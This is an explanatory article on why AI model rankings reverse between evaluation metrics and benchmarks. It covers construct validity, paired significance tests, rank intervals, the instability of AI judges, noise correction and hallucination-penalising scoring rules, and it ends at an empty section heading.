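# Rank reversals between evaluation metrics and what they reveal about construct validity

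## What a rank reversal is and what could cause it

AI developers, their customers and regulators compare models by their benchmark scores, but two sets of scores often put the same models in different orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 are an example from 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and publishes separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads the general index by 166 to 164 and has a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 leads the software engineering index by 167 to 164.

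A rank reversal occurs when model A scores above model B on one metric and below it on another. Newer versions of both models now top the general index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, but a similar split has appeared again. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ran recent models on 206 tasks from eleven fields. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. What such a result means for someone choosing a model depends on its cause, which the scores alone do not show.

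### Benchmarks, metrics and constructs

A benchmark is a set of test items together with a metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into the number by which people rank models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these parts with GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of short grade-school maths word problems. Its metric is exact match, so an answer earns credit only if it is identical to the stored solution. Its makers offer the score as a measure of mathematical reasoning, which is the construct, the property the score should stand for.

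Reliability is the share of the variation in scores between models that would recur if the measurement were repeated. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its construct. A vocabulary quiz that ranks pupils the same way every week is reliable, but it may still be a poor measure of their arithmetic. Validity also depends on how someone interprets the score. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but consider its validity less clear as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

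The idea of construct validity comes from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set it out for cases in which no outside standard can settle what a test measures. An employer can check a block-sorting test against later job performance, but no single behaviour can serve as the standard for a test of anxiety proneness. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and they accumulate evidence to support an interpretation of the test. In their example, scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam, which could reflect anxiety or academic ambition. A correlation of 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale favours anxiety, and negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims count against ambition. One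 of their questions about construct validity describes a reversal, though they don't use the term. They ask how a person with an A on an interest scale for accountants and a B on one for certified public accountants differs from a person with those grades swapped. They also warn, in a point that applies directly to AI benchmarks, that if two tests of one supposed construct correlate less than expected, the correlation cannot show whether the fault lies in one test, in the other, or in the idea of the construct.

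Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a comparison of correlations. Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between measures of different constructs than between measures of the same one. Both are necessary, because every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and a shared method can produce agreement by itself. In one old data set they reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated 0.74 with the same children's ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, so the ratings mostly reflected the rating method. Campbell and Fiske's full test measures several constructs with each of several methods to separate the influence of the trait from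 that of the method.

### What the two metrics have in common

Suppose two metrics score the same answers by different rules. Model A attempts all 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Model B leaves 25 unanswered and gets 65 right and 10 wrong. A scores higher on plain accuracy, 70 to 65, but B scores higher, 55 to 40, if each wrong answer loses a point. Differences in prompts, tools or luck between runs cannot explain this reversal, because both rules score the same answers, though it might not recur on new questions. The reversal comes from the different penalties the two rules give wrong answers, and a user has to decide which penalty fits the job.

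A scoring rule can reverse the order of two models even when neither has produced new results. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) replays the history of GIFT-Eval, a leaderboard for models that forecast time series. Under mean rank, an entry's score is its average place across the tests, so a new entry that places between two older ones on some tests worsens the average of one but not the other. Over 141 updates, 20 pairs in the top ten swapped places this way, with neither entry rerun. A geometric mean reversed none, because an entry's score under that rule does not depend on the other entries.

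The case is different when two benchmarks supposedly measure the same construct. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that competes with Epoch AI's general index. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra 61 on that index, five points below Fable 5.1, whereas Epoch AI ranks Astra higher. If both indices measure general capability, and if the gaps are larger than chance explains, then at least one index also reflects something other than a single general capability, which need not be a defect. Desai, Truong and colleagues point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) that a low correlation between two reasoning benchmarks could mean that one or both are invalid, or that their makers conceive of reasoning in distinct but legitimate ways.

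A reversal between two benchmarks is unsurprising if they supposedly measure different constructs. A model can be stronger in mathematics and weaker at programming, and a buyer who needs a model for programming should look at the programming score. But the reversal is only weak evidence that the constructs are distinct, since other causes could have produced it. Whether Astra and Fable 5.1 swap places depends on which indices are compared. On Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 70 to 67, the same order as on Epoch AI's software engineering index. So the two organisations agree about programming, though they disagree about which model is better in general. However, Artificial Analysis ran Astra in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's, Claude Code, so each of its coding scores measures a model together with its tool.

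### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is chance. The test items are only a sample of the possible items, a model may answer differently on a second attempt, and the grading can vary too. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examines variation in grading on leaderboards where an AI model judges the answers. It runs the same judge repeatedly and measures the share of items on which the lead passes to the other model or becomes a tie between runs. A reversal is established only if both differences, one in each direction, are larger than chance would explain. Leads of two and three points, like those between Astra and Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's indices, can't be said to meet this standard until someone compares them with their margins of error.

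The two rules may also penalize errors differently, as in the example of the 100 questions. Mean rank is a less obvious case, because the penalty for an error under that rule is the number of competitors that move ahead because of it.

A method effect is a difference in scores caused by how the test is run or graded, not by the construct. Much of the method is in the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools and software used to run a model on a benchmark. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard harness, but 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's models. A rival that scored 80% would be well ahead of Astra's first score but well behind its second.

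The people who label or judge the answers are also part of the method. *Whose Gold?* (2026) measured how far scores shift when a different pool of annotators supplies the judgments. Two models less than about 4.3 percentage points apart have at least a 5% chance of trading places. If ten models are spread evenly over the study's observed score range, the probability that at least one changes position is 0.86. Such changes count as chance if the annotators are interchangeable draws from one population, because using a new pool then repeats the same measurement. They are a method effect if the pools differ in kind, for example if one consists of doctors and the other of students.

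Finally, the metrics may measure different constructs, and one model may have more of one property and less of the other. A pattern that recurs across models is evidence for this explanation. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's results in these two areas with its own general score. The advantage in software engineering appears in most generations, which is hard to attribute to luck, while the shortfall in mathematics may be narrowing. But a method effect could also recur if the usual way of running the coding tests happened to suit Claude every time.

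These explanations can combine, so "distinct constructs or noise" is too short a list. Suppose two benchmarks measure exactly the same ability, and model A is truly one point better than model B. If the second benchmark's harness lowers A's score by three points relative to B's, A will lead by one point on the first benchmark and trail by two on the second. With enough items and runs, the evaluator can rule out chance, but the reversal will remain. An evaluator who considered only noise and distinct constructs would then wrongly conclude that the benchmarks measure different abilities. Repetition can't distinguish between scoring rules, method effects and distinct constructs, so separating them takes other checks.

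### How far two rankings agree

Two coefficients summarise the agreement between whole rankings, and both run from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for the same order. In this example, five invented models have scores on two metrics, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

| Model | Metric 1 | Rank | Metric 2 | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 1 | 74 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 80 | 2 | 77 | 1 | 1 |
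| C | 71 | 3 | 69 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 64 | 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 58 | 5 | 55 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rho is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. With *n* models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here that is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that both metrics order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. Of the ten pairs among the five models, only A and B switch order, so tau is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A variant called tau-b corrects for ties.

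Both values look reassuring, but the winner has changed. Neither coefficient gives extra weight to the top of the table, so rho and tau would have been the same if D and E had swapped instead of A and B, leaving the winner unchanged. A changed winner is even harder to detect from these coefficients when more models are compared. If the top two of fifty models trade places and nothing else moves, rho is 0.9999 and tau is 0.998.

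That is almost perfect agreement for a study of what benchmarks have in common, but a buyer who wants the best model would still get a different answer from each metric.

How closely two metrics agree can also depend on how the evaluation is set up. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) ranks models that predict how cells respond to changes in their genes. Two of its metrics, overlap and precision, ranked the models similarly when one setting of the evaluation was 50, with a tau of 0.83. When the setting was raised to 4,000, tau fell to 0.03, meaning that the two metrics ordered a pair of models the same way barely more than half the time. For another pair of metrics, tau fell only from 0.77 to 0.66.

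### How much evidence benchmark makers provide

To explain a reversal, an evaluator needs to know how uncertain the scores are and what supports treating them as measures of the construct. Bean and colleagues checked how often papers that introduce benchmarks include either. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Using keywords, automated screening and manual review, they selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then coded the papers using a common questionnaire.

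Of the 445 papers, 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity, but even an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want could count. Only 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others for similar properties, which is necessary for convergent evidence. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, with "harmlessness" a typical case. Two benchmarks can therefore use the same name for different constructs.

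These percentages depend partly on the reviewers' judgment. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what you'd expect by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, including some of those buyers see most often.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare their results. If two models swap ranks in one of the other 84%, the reader has no published margin of error to compare with the gap between them, and has to go back to the answers on individual items.

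## Testing whether the reversal is only noise

An evaluator who has the answers to individual items can calculate how large a gap chance alone would produce between two models. The result depends on which sources of chance the calculation includes.

### Sources of noise

Chance can affect scores through the selection of items, the models' answers and the grading. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, says the remedy depends on which source is largest, since adding items doesn't reduce disagreement between graders. Answers vary between runs because most models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The number of models also limits how precisely a correlation between two metrics can be estimated. With ten models, the estimate is based on ten data points, however many questions each model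 answered.

Errors in the answer key matter most when models are close to a perfect score, because about half of the answers marked wrong are then correct. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, studied a benchmark in which models choose the sense of a word in context. After three lexicographers reviewed the suspicious items, the team changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. On the corrected version, the best model scored 95.6%, and paired tests found no significant difference among the top three model families.

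A lead can also depend on very few judgments. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between two answers. Huang et al. (2026) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that dropping 0.003% of the votes can change which model ranks first.

Most published margins of error account only for the sampling of items. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that standard confidence intervals leave out variation from prompt wording, temperature and the choice of judge, and that this shortfall gets worse with more data. Adding questions narrows the interval, but the score still depends on the one prompt and judge the evaluator happened to use. Evaluators should therefore treat the uncertainty estimated by the tests below as a minimum.

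### A paired test on the same questions

Suppose two metrics each mark 1,000 questions right or wrong, and models A and B both answer every question. On metric 1, A alone is right on 60 questions and B alone on 45. The questions that both get right, or both get wrong, do not help to decide which model is better, so the test uses only the other 105. If the models were equally good, each of those questions would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √105, or about 10. The actual difference is 15, so

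z = (60 − 45) / √(60 + 45) ≈ 1.5.

Two equally good models would produce a z at least this far from zero about 14% of the time. The usual threshold is 1.96, which corresponds to 5%.

| | A alone right | B alone right | Lead | 95% interval | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 60 | 45 | A by 1.5 points | −0.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Metric 2 | 40 | 80 | B by 4.0 points | 1.9 to 6.1 | 3.7 |

On metric 2 the difference is 40 and its standard deviation is √120, so z is about 3.7. A result that extreme would occur by chance less than once in 3,000 tries.

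Pairing the scores by question greatly reduces the standard error here. Suppose that A scores 70% on metric 2 and B scores 74%. Treating these as unrelated scores gives a standard error of about 2.0 points for the gap, so B's lead would barely reach the threshold. The paired calculation gives 1.1 points, because most questions are easy for both models or hard for both, and that shared variation cancels out. For scores with partial credit, a paired t-test similarly takes the difference between the models on each question and divides the average difference by its standard error.

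The right-or-wrong version is called McNemar's test. When the models differ on only a few questions, an exact version replaces z with coin-toss probabilities. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses the exact version to compare AI judges that are adjacent in a ranking. It counts only the items on which both judges returned a readable verdict, so that a judge does not lose merely because software failed to parse its output. The study makes 18 such comparisons, and at a 5% threshold about one in 20 comparisons between equally good judges would pass by luck. It therefore applies Holm's correction, under which the smallest of the 18 p-values must be below 0.05/18, the next below 0.05/17, and so on until one fails. B's lead on metric 2 would pass even as one of 18 comparisons.

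### Why both differences must pass

B's lead on metric 2 passes the test and A's lead on metric 1 does not, so the reversal is not established. The models may be tied on metric 1, or B may be slightly better on both metrics.

Strong evidence for one lead cannot make up for weak evidence for the other, so the appropriate rule is the intersection-union test. It applies a one-sided test to each lead and takes the larger p-value, which here is 0.07 from metric 1. Running two tests requires no correction, because a false alarm occurs only if both pass. The false alarm rate is highest when one lead is real and the other is zero, and it then equals that of a single test.

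Testing the change in the gap can show that B does relatively better on metric 2, but not that the ranking reverses, because B could be ahead on both metrics. Between metric 1 and metric 2, B gains 5.5 points on A. If the metrics use separate questions, the standard error of that gain is about 1.5 points and z is again about 3.7, which is good evidence that B does relatively better on metric 2. To determine whether A really leads on metric 1, the evaluator needs more questions on that metric. If the proportions stayed the same, A's lead would reach the threshold at about 1,800 questions.

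In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) applied the intersection-union test to real data. They had six models grade the output of coding agents on 55 tasks, with prompts in eight languages, and ranked the models by average score in each language. A pair of models counted as reversed only if each model led in some language and both leads passed a one-sided test. With 15 pairs to test, they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the passing pairs to 5%. Seven of the 15 pairs passed. In the strongest reversal, GPT-4o led GPT-5.4 by about 36 points in English and trailed it by about 11 in Spanish.

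However, the correction accounts only for the number of model pairs. For each pair, Mahmood and colleagues chose the two languages with the strongest opposite gaps and then tested those languages on the same data, which makes the p-values too small. Multiplying each p-value by eight roughly corrects for picking the best of eight languages in each direction, and five of the seven pairs still have p-values below 0.05. The same problem arises when someone searches a large leaderboard for the two metrics that disagree most about a pair of models. One remedy is to choose the metrics using half of the questions and test them on the other half.

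### Confidence intervals for ranks

Testing one pair is enough for a buyer choosing between two models. For a whole leaderboard, an evaluator can use the same paired tests to give each model a range of plausible ranks. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes the method, which tests every pair of models in both directions and applies Holm's correction. A model's best plausible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it. If two of ten models are significantly better than model C and five are significantly worse, C's plausible ranks are 3 to 5.

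The tests have to compare models directly. In the example above, the separate 95% intervals for A and B on metric 2 would overlap, at about 67% to 73% and 71% to 77%, even though the paired test shows a clear difference. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, make this point about leaderboards built from human votes, because a rank depends only on the differences between models. They analysed about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes and compared five models. The estimated order changed with prompt length, but the rank intervals also widened for longer prompts, and beyond a certain length the data did not support any order among several models. Some apparent reversals between short and long prompts could therefore be noise.

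The bootstrap works badly for estimating a range of ranks when models are tied. This seemingly simpler method draws new items at random from the existing ones and ranks the models again each time. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) reports that, on simulated leaderboards where some models were truly equal, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from paired tests.

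An evaluator also has to decide what counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini used results for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, each model had a clear rank. When they treated each subject as one observation, the average scores stayed the same, but the intervals overlapped and three models could have ranked fourth. The first analysis shows how the models compare on this set of questions, while the second shows how they would compare if someone drew new subjects. Most people who consult a leaderboard want to know how models will do on work that is not on the test, so the wider intervals are usually the relevant ones.

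With so many observations, even a trivial lead can be statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin in advance, for example two percentage points, and testing whether the lead exceeds it. For a reversal, both leads must exceed the margin. B's 4.0-point lead on metric 2 would fail this test with a two-point margin, because its interval starts at 1.9.

Leaderboards with AI judges have similar limits. *Pinned and Still Unstable* ranks ten models on three such leaderboards, giving nine adjacent pairs on each. With the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, four to six of the nine pairs were statistically indistinguishable, and across all four judges the range was two to seven. The study attributes this mainly to the limited sample of prompts, so most of the uncertainty would remain even with a perfectly consistent judge.

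### Whether an AI judge repeats its own ranking

AI judges add noise of their own, even when they receive the same request twice. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) audited AI judges with 52,988 requests. They preregistered the pass marks, fixing them before they collected the data. The judges ranked candidate solutions to arithmetic problems, not AI models.

In the first part of the audit, a judge read part of each of four solutions and estimated the probability that its final answer was correct. Zhu and Zhang ranked the solutions by these probabilities, repeated the requests and compared the rankings. The median Spearman's rho was 0.400, well below the pass mark of 0.90, although the median change in the probabilities was only 0.007. The rankings changed so much because there was very little difference to rank. In about 84% of the problems, all four solutions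 were correct or all four were wrong, and the closest two probabilities typically differed by less than a billionth. Averaging more answers would not have helped much. In a simulation with 748,000 requests, the rankings missed the pass mark in all 500 attempts.

In the second part, a judge ranked ten candidates, and Zhu and Zhang sent 100 identical requests again the next day. The full ranking matched in 78 cases, below the pass mark of 99, but the top choice matched in 95, and the judge put 98.6% of the pairs in the same order. The judge therefore looks more stable to an evaluator who only needs the best candidate than to one who uses the whole ranking.

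Repeats on the same day agreed about as often as repeats on different days (80.5% and 80.0%), so the passage of time did not cause the disagreement. The likely cause is that a shared server processes many customers' requests together, and the mix slightly alters the arithmetic. When Zhu and Zhang ran a model on their own server with software designed to prevent this, disagreement was low while the server was quiet but rose 8.4-fold under heavy load.

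These results come from tasks with many near-ties, so they do not show that leaderboards are equally unstable. Benchmark scores average over many items, which removes much of a judge's inconsistency. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with lists as answers, an AI judge graded three models' answers five times. Its scores varied on 10% to 14% of the items, but no model's overall score differed by more than 0.0017 across runs or from its published value. The smallest gap between any two models was 0.027, about 16 times as large.

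Consistency also varies with the judge, the task and the temperature. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one leaderboard when it judged the same answers again at temperature zero, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% but picked the same top models in all ten runs. The two Sonnet judges changed their own top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), an AI examiner gave identical marks 89% to 94% of the time on structured physics questions, but only about 10% of the time on individual essays. Earlier studies summarised in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% of the time at a temperature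 of 1.

Repeating the test does not expose method effects, such as a judge's tendency to favour the answer it reads first. An evaluator can detect this tendency by swapping the order of the answers.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise also lowers the correlation between two metrics, so they appear less related than they are. An evaluator who knows the reliability of each metric can estimate the correlation without the noise, using a formula by the psychologist Charles Spearman.

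The derivation starts by treating each model's score as a true value plus noise, so that the score on metric 1 is *T*₁ + *e*₁ and the score on metric 2 is *T*₂ + *e*₂. Suppose that the noise in each metric is unrelated to the true values and to the noise in the other metric. Then it adds nothing, on average, to the covariance between the two scores, which is the same as the covariance between *T*₁ and *T*₂. But it does increase the variance of each score. Reliability is the variance of the true values divided by the total variance, so the standard deviation of each score equals that of its true values divided by the square root of its reliability. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, and therefore

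observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2),

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2).

Suppose two metrics have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 and a correlation of 0.45. The square root of the product of the reliabilities is about 0.65, so the estimated true correlation is 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69. Even if these metrics measured exactly the same property, their correlation would average only about 0.65.

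One way to estimate reliability is to split the items into two halves, correlate the models' scores on them, and adjust for the shorter length with the Spearman–Brown formula. Under this formula, a test *K* times as long as one with reliability *r* has reliability *Kr* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*). In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, a benchmark with 50 items and a reliability of 0.80 would reach 0.89 with 100 items and 0.94 with 200. The split captures only the noise that differs between the halves. If the same judge graded both, its biases count as true differences between the models. Separating those biases from true differences requires the variance components that a later check estimates.

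The correction fails if the errors in the two metrics are correlated, which is likely when the metrics share items or graders. For example, if the shared questions happen to suit model A, both of its scores rise. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* shows that correlated errors can push the observed correlation up or down, and Spearman's formula doesn't account for either effect. Suppose the two metrics above had a true correlation of zero, but their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The observed correlation would be about 0.17, and the formula would raise it to 0.27, further from the true value.

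It also fails with small panels. If the correlation of 0.45 came from 15 models, its 95% interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.78. The correction would widen it to −0.12 to 1.21, which includes impossible values. With 50 models, the corrected interval would still run from 0.30 to 1.00, so the evaluator could not rule out that the two metrics measured the same thing. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the reliabilities as known exactly. In practice, a correlation found in a handful of models may disappear when more are added, as one involving safety scores did when the panel grew from 7 to 18 models.

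The corrected values are unstable in both simulations and real data. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, a study of psychological tests, simulated realistic data with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were impossible. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applied the formula to two statistics that researchers compute for each training image of an image classifier. The corrected correlation within a class was above 1 or below −1 for 70 of 100 classes. A corrected value above 1 is a sign that the reliabilities are too low, the sample is too small or the errors are related. It does not mean that the metrics agree perfectly, and lowering it to 1 would hide the problem.

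### Closely matched models

A benchmark's reliability also depends on the panel of models tested. The numerator of reliability is the variance of the models' true scores, which is smaller when the panel includes only the best models than when it also includes weak ones. This reduction is called restriction of range, and it affects most comparisons that buyers care about.

Suppose a benchmark's noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. Across a wide panel of models, the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so reliability is 100/(100 + 9), or 0.92. Among the top models, the true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, so reliability falls to 4/(4 + 9), or 0.31. Each score is as precise as before, but the true differences between models are now smaller than the noise. Two equally noisy benchmarks that measured the same ability would correlate at 0.92 across the wide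 panel and 0.31 among the top models.

An evaluator who saw only the correlation of 0.31 might conclude that the benchmarks measured different abilities. Correcting it for noise with the reliability of 0.92 from the benchmark's documentation would raise it only to about 0.34, although the true correlation is 1. The reliabilities have to be estimated from the same models as the correlation.

Precision can also be worse among the strongest models. If they answer nearly every item correctly, few items are left to separate them. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a benchmark can then have high overall reliability but almost none among these models. The remedy is to add harder items that can separate them.

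The standard error of measurement avoids some of this trouble because it expresses noise in points. It is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). With a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90, it is about 1.6 points, which gives a margin of roughly 3 points either side of a single model's score. The margin for the gap between two models is larger, about 4.4 points if their errors are independent. An evaluator without access to the individual answers can compare a published lead with this larger margin, although a paired test would be more precise.

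### How many reversals to expect

Some reversals are inevitable whenever two metrics correlate less than perfectly. If the scores follow a normal distribution on both metrics and correlate *r*, the expected share of model pairs in opposite orders is

arccos(*r*) / π.

The formula comes from the gaps between two models drawn at random. Their gap on metric 1 and their gap on metric 2 also correlate *r*. After rescaling, each pair of gaps is a point equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre of a circle. The gaps have opposite signs in two wedges, each with an angle of arccos(*r*), so the wedges cover arccos(*r*)/π of the circle.

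| Correlation between the metrics | Expected share of pairs reversed |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |

A leaderboard with 20 models has 190 pairs, so two metrics that correlate 0.95 should still order about 19 of them differently. A few reversals on such a leaderboard are therefore no reason to think either metric is flawed.

Real benchmarks disagree more often than that. *Benchmark^2* (2026) compared mathematics benchmarks and found a Kendall's tau of about 0.62 to 0.71 between AIME 2024, a set of American school competition problems, and the others. Without ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau)/2, so AIME 2024 and another mathematics benchmark put about 15% to 19% of the pairs in opposite orders. Changing the judge can have at least as large an effect. On one leaderboard in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini and the Sonnet judges put 18% to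 29% of the pairs in opposite orders, although some answers had been cut short, which affected these figures.

The formula and the correction for noise can be combined to estimate roughly how many reversals would remain if both metrics were perfectly reliable. In the earlier example, the observed correlation of 0.45 implies that 35% of pairs are reversed, and the corrected correlation of 0.69 implies 26%. Perfectly reliable metrics would therefore remove only about a quarter of the reversals. For the two benchmarks that measured the same ability, they would remove all of the reversals. Noise alone would reverse about 13% of the pairs in the wide panel and 40% of the pairs among the top models.

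## Scoring the same answers by different rules

After ruling out chance, an evaluator can check the scoring rules without running the models again. The evaluator rescores the same answers under a different rule and sees whether the models' ranking changes. Any change must come from the rule, as in the earlier example of the 100 questions.

When the two metrics belong to different benchmarks, the evaluator can score the answers from one benchmark by the other's rule. If the two benchmarks then rank the models alike, the rules explain the reversal. If they still disagree, the tasks, the harness or chance caused at least part of it. Rescoring requires records detailed enough to apply the other rule. For example, a file that marks each answer only as right or wrong can't be rescored by a rule that treats refusals differently from errors.

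### Three leaders from one set of answers

Artificial Analysis publishes three scores from the same answers on its benchmark of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models cannot search for the answers and are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than answering wrongly. Another AI model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A partially correct response is accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8.

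If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of responses in these four categories, the scores are

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*),

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so lower is better. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and partial answers and refusals count as zero.

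A different model leads on each metric in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy. The standings below predate Claude Fable 5.2. Entries marked "about" or "at most" are derived from the published figures.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% (1st) | about 59% | at most about 48% |
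| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% (2nd) | 4% (1st) |
| Net score | 46 (3rd) | 54 (1st) | at most 46 |

Fable 5.1's share of wrong answers is its accuracy minus its net score, or 68 − 46 = 22%. If *c* and *i* are the shares of all questions that Carbon gets right and wrong, its net score gives *c* − *i* = 0.54 and its hallucination rate gives *i* = 0.11 × (1 − *c*). Solving the two equations shows that Carbon is right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%.

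Fable 5.1 therefore leads Carbon by about 9 points on accuracy but trails it by 8 on net score. Even if the new version had kept only 1,000 questions, the standard errors of these gaps would be about 2.1 and 3.2 points, treating the two models' scores as independent. Both gaps are larger than chance would explain, so the reversal is established.

### The break-even penalty

Accuracy and net score are two cases of one rule, which gives a point for each right answer and subtracts a penalty *k* for each wrong one. Accuracy sets *k* at 0 and the net score sets it at 1. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22*k* and Carbon scores about 58.6 − 4.6*k*. The two are equal when

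*k* = (68 − 58.6) / (22 − 4.6) ≈ 0.54.

Fable 5.1 leads if the penalty for an error is less than 0.54 of the credit for a right answer, and Carbon leads if the penalty is larger. Artificial Analysis rounds its figures, so the true break-even penalty could be between about 0.48 and 0.60.

A penalty is easier to judge as a level of confidence, and Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the conversion. A model that is right with probability *q* expects to gain *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) by answering and nothing by declining. Answering is worthwhile only if *q* exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). If *t* stands for this threshold, the penalty that produces it is

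*k* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% to a penalty of 9. The formula gives a penalty of 3 for a threshold of 75%, although the paper prints 2. The break-even penalty of 0.54 corresponds to a threshold of about 35%, or 32% to 38% allowing for rounding.

The 35% is also the approximate share of right answers among the extra answers Fable 5.1 gives compared with Carbon. Per 100 questions, it gives about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. A user who can easily check answers may want those extra attempts, but one who would act on them unchecked probably would not.

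Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, but by the same calculation it can overtake Carbon only if each error cancels out roughly four or more right answers, which corresponds to a threshold of about 80%.

Some pairs of models have no break-even point. If one model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than another, it leads at every penalty. The penalty also doesn't affect the ranking of models that answer every question either correctly or incorrectly. Each model's score is *c* − *k*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of all questions it answers correctly, and this score increases with *c* for any penalty *k*.

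These calculations apply to the answers the models actually gave. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, their instruction to answer only when confident does not specify a numerical penalty for errors. If the instructions named a penalty of 0.5, Carbon might attempt more questions and Fable 5.1 might attempt fewer, and the break-even point would move. Part of the difference between the two models could come from how each interprets "confident".

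Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions for this reason. They argue that when the threshold is unstated, no model can be best in general unless it is always correct, but a single model might be best at every stated threshold. An evaluator could test this by running the models at several stated thresholds and comparing their right and wrong answers at each. This requires collecting new answers rather than rescoring existing ones.

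### Knowledge and willingness to abstain

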